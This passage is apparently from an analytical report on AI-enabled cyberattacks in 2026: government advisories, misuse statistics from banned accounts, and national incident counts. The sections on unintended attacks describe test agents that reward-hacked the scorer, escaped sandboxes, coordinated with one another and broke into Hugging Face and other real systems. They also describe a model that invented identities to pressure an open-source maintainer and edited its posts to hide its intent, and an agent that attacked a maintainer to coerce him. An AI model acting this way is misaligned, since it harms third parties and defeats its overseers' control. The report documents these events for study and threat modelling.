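In the cases so far, the victims lost data or money. Attacks on industrial control systems could do a different kind of damage. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency, 2026) warned that attackers were targeting one type of industrial control computer, the Siemens programmable logic controller, in the United States. The document, advisory AA26-231A, came out on 19 August (NSA, 2026).

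The attackers used AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses and looked like ordinary monitoring software. The targets were mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. As far as the public account goes, people ran the operation. The agencies did not name the attackers or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts.

The observed activity was mostly preparation. The attackers looked for controllers reachable from the internet and tested their code against particular controller models. They also read and wrote data on controllers, which counts as an intrusion. The agencies thought the attackers might be studying the devices, testing what they could do, or preparing for later disruption. The advisory describes more serious effects, including stopped production, damaged equipment and injured workers, only as possibilities. *U.S. Agencies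 Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

An attacker who breaks into a controller needs few further steps to cause a physical effect, because the data they write may directly set a pump's speed. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who heads a company that tests the security of industrial systems. He called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and expects the second half to require few resources. Greig also reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions about two weeks earlier. Those attacks also targeted controllers and allegedly involved Iranian hackers.

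Some of the attacks that summer had physical effects. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. She also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the national electricity supply. A specialist at Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents.

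These reports do not establish that AI has already caused physical harm to infrastructure. The agencies reported AI-written scripts, and the press reported changed water pressure. Sabin connects the two through the type of device, which had played a key part in the water attacks, but that does not show that AI-written code changed the pressure anywhere.

The experts Sabin interviewed were cautious about how much AI had added. Suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years, and its weaknesses are old. The hackers once had to obtain a controller or read through its manuals before they could attack it, and an AI model now shortens that work.

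### The FBI warning of 5 December 2026

The FBI reported in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had used agentic frameworks since at least October against organisations around the world, including government bodies and police forces. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agents automated several stages of the attacks, from studying the target to taking its data. In the campaigns documented so far, humans still chose the targets and supervised the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

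The warning covers preparation and intrusion. The FBI reported no physical effects, though its phrase "critical infrastructure" can suggest them. Attacks on infrastructure organisations often target their email or customer portals, and the FBI's advice is mainly about such systems: web applications, cloud services and connections to suppliers.

The account is based on the bureau's own investigations and on reports from victims and others. Investigators infer that an AI agent is involved from behaviour such as very fast decisions, failed requests that are altered and resent almost at once, and the use of passwords the intruder has just found. These are sensible clues, but conventional automated tools can produce some of them.

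The FBI gave few details from which to judge the scale of the attacks. It did not name the agencies under attack, identify those responsible or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). A few days earlier, CISA had acknowledged "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The Hacker News notes that CISA also did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

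In October, Microsoft described a group aligned with the Chinese state whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems after an attack on a shared supplier. In several cases, the group gained powerful access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The same month, CrowdStrike, a security company, described another China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine. That is a low success rate, but it is more victims than GTG-1002 is known to have had, because the group tried far more targets. The Hacker News summarises both reports.

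### What case reports can and cannot establish

There is now strong evidence that AI agents can carry out most of an intrusion, and a single well-supported case is enough to prove it. In late 2025, this claim depended heavily on one AI developer's account of its own product. A year later, American agencies and several security companies had reported similar attacks, and Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, found similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

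Published cases can't show how often attackers use AI, because investigators choose the ones that interest them. Anthropic acknowledges that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it has found. It also sees only what people do with Claude, so it misses anyone who uses an open-weight model instead, and a successful spy may leave no trace with the victim either. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Google's view that so many groups now use AI that defenders should expect it to play some role in attacks. Google may well be right, but its view comes from analysts' experience of many groups.

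The companies that publish these reports also have something to gain from them. It is embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that spies used its product, which makes the basic admission more believable, but a story about a model that can do the work of a team of hackers also advertises the model. Anthropic ended its GTG-1002 report by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, and mentioned that its investigators had relied on Claude themselves. When the company published its September 2026 report, one social media user quoted by The National (2026) complained that it "cannot be verified". Google used its zero-day report to promote its own AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. These incentives are a reason to trust the dates, targets and outcomes more than words like "unprecedented", and to give extra weight to a case that a second organisation has seen for itself.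 They are not a reason to think the attacks were invented.

Urgent language helps government agencies persuade companies to install patches. The Siemens advisory, for example, calls the danger "not a theoretical risk". The reconnaissance has happened, but the injuries and explosions a reader might imagine are still theoretical.

Case reports are weakest on whether an attack would have happened without AI, because investigators cannot observe the same attack without it. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking how much AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but its investigators still have to guess what the attacker would have done unaided. The answer probably varies by case. Without AI, the ransomware seller might have had nothing to sell. The Chinese and Russian state groups would almost certainly have spied on somebody, though perhaps on fewer targets at once. *Threat Actor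 Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, Arete's report on a separate campaign against firewalls, concludes that AI improves efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. The comparison is even harder for infrastructure, because attackers had disrupted power and water systems before they had AI. Even if an AI-written script were proven to have changed a town's water pressure, the same hackers might have been able to do it without AI, given a manual and a few more weeks.

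## Reported attacks by AI systems that nobody intended

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) resembles the case reports on criminals and spies. Hugging Face said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the entire attack and obtained some internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys that the company's services use. The company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker was running, but said it might be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none.

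Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and nobody at the company had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model could do for an attacker and which safeguards it will need. The company would learn little about a model's ability if it refused to attack, so it switches some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking, the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, or the second model that reviews risky actions. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for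 signs of trouble did not cover these runs either.

The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study the records on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model.

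The agents got out of OpenAI's closed test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI had also meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until the company locks them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
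| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder took any OpenAI data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity with Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets, and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, part of which they placed in a public dataset. They collected keys to the company's cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform. During the attack, they also used the account of a customer at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and took over someone's application on the cloud service Modal. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

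Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and its published software was clean. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never went into a release. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. Later that month, Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, which reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and showed that the intruder was inside its systems for about two and a half days.

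Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort its security alerts. OpenAI learned of its own role partly by chance. Its investigators found some Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

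OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as its designers intended. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 account for 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way round the rules.

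OpenAI describes the attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, as a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already knew how to compute the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They thought Hugging Face might hold data showing how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how the flags were obtained.

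Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to join. One hesitated over running unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". These details are less certain than the dates and the damage, because the investigators had too many records to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

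### Claude and targets that turned out to be real

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the cause as a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. After a wider search, Anthropic counted four incidents:

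- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
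- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

A British case from the same summer did less damage, but the model behaved more strangely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did 122 runs of hacking exercises across seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

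In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several online identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

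AISI blames the misbehaviour on a hard task, a persistent model, open internet access and monitoring that wasn't designed for the purpose. A mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately in some runs. The mistake can't be the whole cause, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to deceive people or forbidden it to do so. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In its August report, AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not say how far the model understood that its targets were real.

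### A threat model without a motive

A threat model usually starts with an attacker who wants something from the victim. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI wanted test results, and their agents carried out the attacks to complete a task. Fear of arrest may deter a ransomware gang, but it can't deter an operator who does not know that an attack is under way. Liability could still make operators more careful beforehand, as it does with other dangerous equipment.

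The choice of target is also harder to foresee. Agents went to Hugging Face because it might store material about their test, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name. A firm that listed its enemies and its valuables would have missed both reasons. Organisations that run places where developers share code or data have more reason than others to plan for this, because an agent stuck on a technical task is likely to look there for help. Such places include Hugging Face, the Python library, and GitHub, where AISI's agent approached the library's maintainer.

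An attacking AI system can be more capable than defenders expect if they judge by the models on sale. The main intruder at Hugging Face was an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and an unusually large computing budget. Developers run their strongest models with the weakest restrictions on their research networks, so these attacks may start there first.

The harm in these attacks is a by-product. No one demands a ransom or sells the data, but an agent may carelessly delete records or leave private files publicly accessible. An attack may also end for reasons other than the victim's defenses. Activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down.

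The victim cannot see any of this at first. Hugging Face saw stolen keys and an intruder spreading through its network, and it responded as it would have to a criminal. The day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an "attacker" and a shift toward AI-led hacking operations. The right first steps are the same for accidental and deliberate attacks, but a victim can end an accidental one quickly by asking the operator to switch off the agents, if the victim knows who the operator is. Some intrusions that victims have blamed on unknown criminals may have been accidental, though nobody has shown that this is common.

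### Whether bad test design explains it

Many security specialists saw no need for a new category. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called the OpenAI case "a classic containment failure". The company had deliberately turned off the guardrails, the methods were ordinary, and describing a model as too powerful to contain also helps advertise it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly separates what the models did from what the system around them permitted. In July, Anthropic likewise described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the model.

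The test conditions clearly mattered. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as planned. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions of its public product. SANS advised readers to suspect marketing until an independent source corroborated the story. Hugging Face's logs and the outside investigation have since corroborated it.

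Internet access explains how an agent could reach a stranger's system, but not why the agent attacked it. AISI's case is useful here because the agent did not have to escape to get online. The testers had allowed internet access and expected the agent to use it to download tools.

Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation in September after examining the models more closely. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the test's design fully explained the behavior, changing the model should have made little difference.

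OpenAI's earlier records weaken a second version of the objection, that a model ordered to hack will hack, because they include two agents whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In May, during training on ordinary work, one agent could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and tried to break into an internal service to reach them. Another, looking for a missing file of protein data, searched Hugging Face with an access key that one of the site's users had accidentally exposed. Both agents were still in training, however, and lacked the safeguards of a finished product.

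Better isolation would have stopped most of these attacks, but unintended attacks still belong in threat models, just as ransomware does even though offline backups limit most ransom attacks. An intrusion can now happen without any person having chosen the victim, and defenders who plan only for human attackers will overlook that possibility. Lawmakers must also decide whether to cover such incidents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that a bill in the US Congress would exempt events during "structured testing" from its reporting duty.

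### How far the danger extends beyond tests

The published figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens. AISI's 10 runs in 122 come to about 8%, but most of the actions came from a single agent, and later agents picked up accounts and instructions it had left behind. Anthropic found its four incidents, seven runs in all, after searching roughly 481 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack a real target, so the resulting rate is no more informative than AISI's. Neither figure describes an agent with normal safeguards doing office work for a company. All the confirmed intrusions were reported by organisations that had the staff to search their own records and were willing to publish what they found.

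The cases are weak evidence for the risk of a catastrophic attack. None had a physical effect, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had aims beyond the exercise. An agent looking for a flag in such an exercise might enter a power company's network by accident, but there is no evidence yet of how likely that is or what the agent would do there.

Unintended hostile behaviour has also occurred outside tests. Anthropic cites an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which offered code to a widely used open-source project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. It did not break into anything.

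In September Anthropic reported that it had found no other case as severe as the four in the 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking tests. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In August AISI had seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but warned that such behaviour could become more common as models become more capable and easier to obtain.

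## What AI companies' records of banned accounts show

Companies choose unusual attacks for their case reports, so records of banned accounts give a wider view. When an AI company bans someone for misusing its model for cyberattacks, it can review what that person asked the model to do, whether or not an attack followed. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and their complaint about gaps in ATT&CK came out of this work.

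Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators had found the accounts. The company summarized each account's activity and matched the actions in it to ATT&CK entries. In total, it matched 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the activity was preparation. The largest group of techniques was developing capabilities, ATT&CK's term for making the tools for an attack beforehand. Nearly everyone who used these techniques wanted malware.

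| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities | 69% |
| Writing malware (included in the row above) | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Far fewer accounts used Claude inside a network they had broken into, and only 54 used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement, gaining wider permissions, taking data out and doing damage together made up 8.7% of all recorded actions. Attacks on cloud systems, which are common in real intrusions, were also rare.

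These shares describe requests to Claude, so they are a poor guide to how far the attackers got. An experienced intruder may not need help to move through a network, and would appear in the data only as someone who asked for malware. Another user may have written malware that never left their own computer.

### A score that adds three parts

Anthropic gives each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat from the actor, the model's contribution to the harm the actor wanted, and the impact, whether observed or potential. The traditional security formula instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, on the reasoning that an attack will fail if any of them is missing.

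The choice matters most when one part is zero. In the invented example below, the three parts each range from 0 to 10 and have equal weight.

| Account | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum (out of 30) | Product (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrote working malware; no known victim | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| B: sent clumsy phishing emails; a few victims | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
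| C: robbed a large company after Claude refused to help | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

Multiplication gives account A no risk at all, so an investigator with time for only one account would choose B. Addition puts A well ahead of B, which is the result Anthropic wants because it hopes to catch malware before anyone uses it. Multiplication would also give no risk to a case Guru and colleagues describe, in which a beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself, because there is no intent.

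Account C has the highest sum although the model made no difference, so a high score does not necessarily mean that AI helped the attacker much. In C's case, multiplying is better than adding for measuring how much harm AI caused. Anthropic accepts that its scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores rank cases by how much each one should worry a defender.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

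Anthropic sorts the scores into low, medium, high and critical. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI later in their attacks. The use of Claude to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing capabilities fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

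Those changes fit the explanation, but they are small next to the jump in the ratings, so something else probably pushed the ratings up as well. Guru and colleagues call the shift in techniques subtle. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

The cutoff may explain part of the increase. If many accounts sat just below the line between low and medium, a small rise in scores would move many of them over it. Detection may also have improved, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and investigators who see more of an account's activity will find more to worry about. Claude also became more capable during the year, so the same request might have scored higher for the model's contribution in February 2026 than it would have the previous spring.

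Anthropic also concludes that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from a rising share within a selected set of accounts, because the share could have risen even if the total number of attackers fell.

### Skill as a guide to danger

Attackers' technical skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly related to their risk scores, though security teams often judge attackers by both. Skill is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score, and the number of techniques for about 7%.

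Attackers' skill was only weakly related to the number of techniques they used. According to Anthropic, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have pointed to a mature, well-funded operation. The comparison with five years ago is loose, because the 16 techniques include things people asked a model about, while older counts came largely from intrusions that defenders had investigated.

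How an account used the model was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set, and no other technique was as strongly associated with a high score. The scoring method may explain some of this difference, because Anthropic also scores individual techniques and rates lateral movement among the most serious.

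The finding complicates threat models that rank attackers by skill or resources, as RAND's operational capacity levels do. Defenders use such rankings to decide which attacks a system must withstand. If only amateurs would target it, it need not withstand attacks that amateurs can't carry out. In the second half of the year, however, Guru and colleagues saw more attackers of low and moderate skill using Claude in live operations. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning that Google gave in September.

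But skill could still matter despite the weak correlation, because it could have two strong and opposite effects on the score. Skilled attackers can do more damage, which raises the impact part of the score, but they need less help, which lowers the part for the model's contribution. Because Anthropic adds the two parts, the total might barely correlate with skill even if experts still succeed far more often than beginners.

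How accounts were selected for the study could have a similar effect. If investigators tend to notice accounts that look either very skilled or very dangerous, the study will include few that are neither, and skill and danger will seem less related than they are among attackers in general. Defenders have good reason to stop assuming that amateurs are harmless, but these data don't show that an amateur with Claude is as dangerous as an intelligence agency.

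### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have seen

OpenAI's and Google's misuse reports consist mainly of examples, so they can't confirm Anthropic's percentages. But they are relevant to whether AI creates new kinds of attack and how much it increases the scale of existing ones.

The companies largely agree that AI has mostly helped attackers do what they already did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers who added AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had made attackers more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May, the group added that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that most malicious use consists of producing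 text, code or media, and that attackers gain speed, scale and resilience from it.

Anthropic's team searched its summaries for ATT&CK techniques, so it could not have counted behaviour with no ATT&CK entry. The fact that every action in its data fitted an entry therefore adds less to this agreement than it seems to.

Two of OpenAI's later reports contain little about hacking. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence operations. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so these reports are not evidence that hackers have stopped using ChatGPT.

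The evidence on scale comes mostly from Google. Its analysts draw on Gemini usage and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, which lets them also see attacks that used other companies' models. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. The analysts thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. In September, they reported that an attacker, apparently seeking money, had used agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*).

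Microsoft (2026) similarly reported in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI has shortened the security cycle "from days to minutes". Defenders benefit too, but Microsoft warned that attackers had gained the advantage, according to Coker (2026) in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*.

In November, Google's analysts said they believed they had found the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system watched for security patches, worked out which flaw each one corrected, and wrote and launched an attack on it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

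Google's statements leave some doubt about how little the people did. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports that Google also announced that the threat had reached "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are compatible if a person set up and started the system but took no part in the intrusions. Alternatively, one may describe the general level of threat and the other a single operation.

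Even then, Google did not report a new method of attack. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that such attacks do not depend on "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed problems with greater speed and scale. However, OpenAI's description from a year earlier no longer covers everything. Although criminals have long studied patches to find out what to attack, a system that does so continuously and unattended is a new workflow.

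### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from a larger number that it banned for malicious cyber activity during the year, choosing those with enough detail to classify. Somebody who asked two careful questions and left would be less likely to qualify than somebody who spent a week building malware with Claude Code. This may help explain why 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code. The sample also excludes attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and they may well be more careful than those it did catch.

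One attacker could also hold several of the 832 accounts, and several attackers could share one. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers who register accounts automatically, use up free trials and reach models through intermediaries that hide their identities. Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, so their figure of "69% of actors" is less exact than it sounds.

Some attackers also divide their work among several models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who appeared to do this. If a criminal writes phishing emails with one company's model and malware with another's, each company will record a narrower and less worrying operation than the real one.

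Records of banned accounts also leave out misuse of open-weight models, which need no account. Otto notes that the system behind the November attack combined leading commercial models with models that ran locally, so no AI company's account records would have covered all of it. This gap could widen as safeguards improve, because blocked attackers have a reason to move to models that nobody monitors. A fall in banned accounts might then mean either that misuse has declined or that it has moved to those models.

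The study sorts accounts by technique and risk, so it does not show how many belonged to individuals, criminal groups or states. It can't include unintended AI attacks, because in those no customer set out to break the rules. It also provides almost no information about catastrophic attacks. The risk score combines possible and observed harm with two other components, so it can't show how much damage an attack did. GTG-1002 could therefore reach the maximum score with only a handful of confirmed intrusions.

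## What counts of incidents and software flaws show

Unlike records of banned accounts, which start with the attacker, incident counts start with the victims, so they include attacks that used any company's model, an open-weight model or no AI. If AI lets attackers work faster and reach more targets, these counts should eventually rise. Several did rise in the autumn of 2026, but none of them separates attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't, so the main clue to whether AI contributed is the timing of the increases.

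### Britain's annual figures

The NCSC receives reports of attacks, picks out those that need its help, and rates some of these as nationally significant, the top three of its six severity categories. The figures for the last three years come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and Constantin's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026).

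| Year to 31 August | Reports | Needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In the latest year, reports rose by 6%, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. These changes don't reliably show whether AI is making attacks more common or more severe. The agency rated nearly half of the incidents it supported as nationally significant in 2025, compared with about a fifth in 2024 and a quarter in 2026. The unusually high share in 2025 could reflect a run of bad luck for large British organisations or a change in how staff applied the rating.

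The annual count closed on 31 August 2026, so it covers almost none of the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dates from September.

The rise was reported without a figure. It may also look larger than it is, because Martin reports that the NCSC finds the new agentic frameworks noisy and easy to detect. An agent that tries every possible way in leaves many more traces than a patient human intruder. The NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier, in which case it could detect fewer attacks even as attacks increased.

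Three weeks before that post, according to Martin, British officials had said that the surge in newly found flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements probably concern different things, so they may not conflict. The November attacks used old weaknesses, so their number could grow even if attackers exploited none of the newly found flaws. Some attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without changing the total.

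The annual review also found that 88% of incidents at large organisations started in one of four ways: an attacker exploited an application open to the internet, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service. AI agents use these routes too, so the figure is almost no help in judging how many of the incidents involved AI, though it is a good guide to what organisations should protect.

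### The autumn rise in Japan and New Zealand

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published the most striking numbers in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of personal data leaks through unauthorised access.

| Month of report, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports with an unknown number of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
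| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

Companies filed reports in early October at about five times September's daily rate. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year.

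Some of the jump may come from the reporting rules. When one company handles data for another, both may report the same event, so a break-in at a payroll provider with 60 clients could add 61 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, a Nippon.com headline from December 2026, suggests that this happens in practice. The commission also dates each case by when it received the first report, which may be weeks after the intrusion began. But the table leaves out public bodies and industries that report through other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications.

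Double reporting probably isn't the whole explanation. In late October, an insurer, a discount retailer, a video game publisher and a university all announced possible leaks after intrusions into their websites or other systems, which looks more like many separate break-ins than one. Nippon.com's staff wrote in *Double Trouble* (2026) that AI powered many of the attacks behind the Japanese figures. They may be right, but the regulator's table doesn't record which tools the attackers used, so it can't be used to check the claim.

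New Zealand had a similar year on a smaller scale. Its own National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) recorded 1,131 incidents in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,164 in the first quarter of 2026 (NCSC NZ, *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights*, 2026), then 1,129 in the second (NCSC NZ, *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026*, 2026). July to September was the busiest quarter in two years (NCSC NZ, *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years*, 2026).

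Incidents rose in two countries at around the time that British and American agencies saw attackers adopt agentic frameworks. The timing is reasonable evidence that AI contributed to the rise, but it is a poor guide to how much. A newly discovered weakness in a widely used product would also raise the counts, as would publicity that led companies to search their own records. New Zealand's quarter ended on 30 September, before most of the activity in the British and American warnings.

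### Verizon's 31 percent

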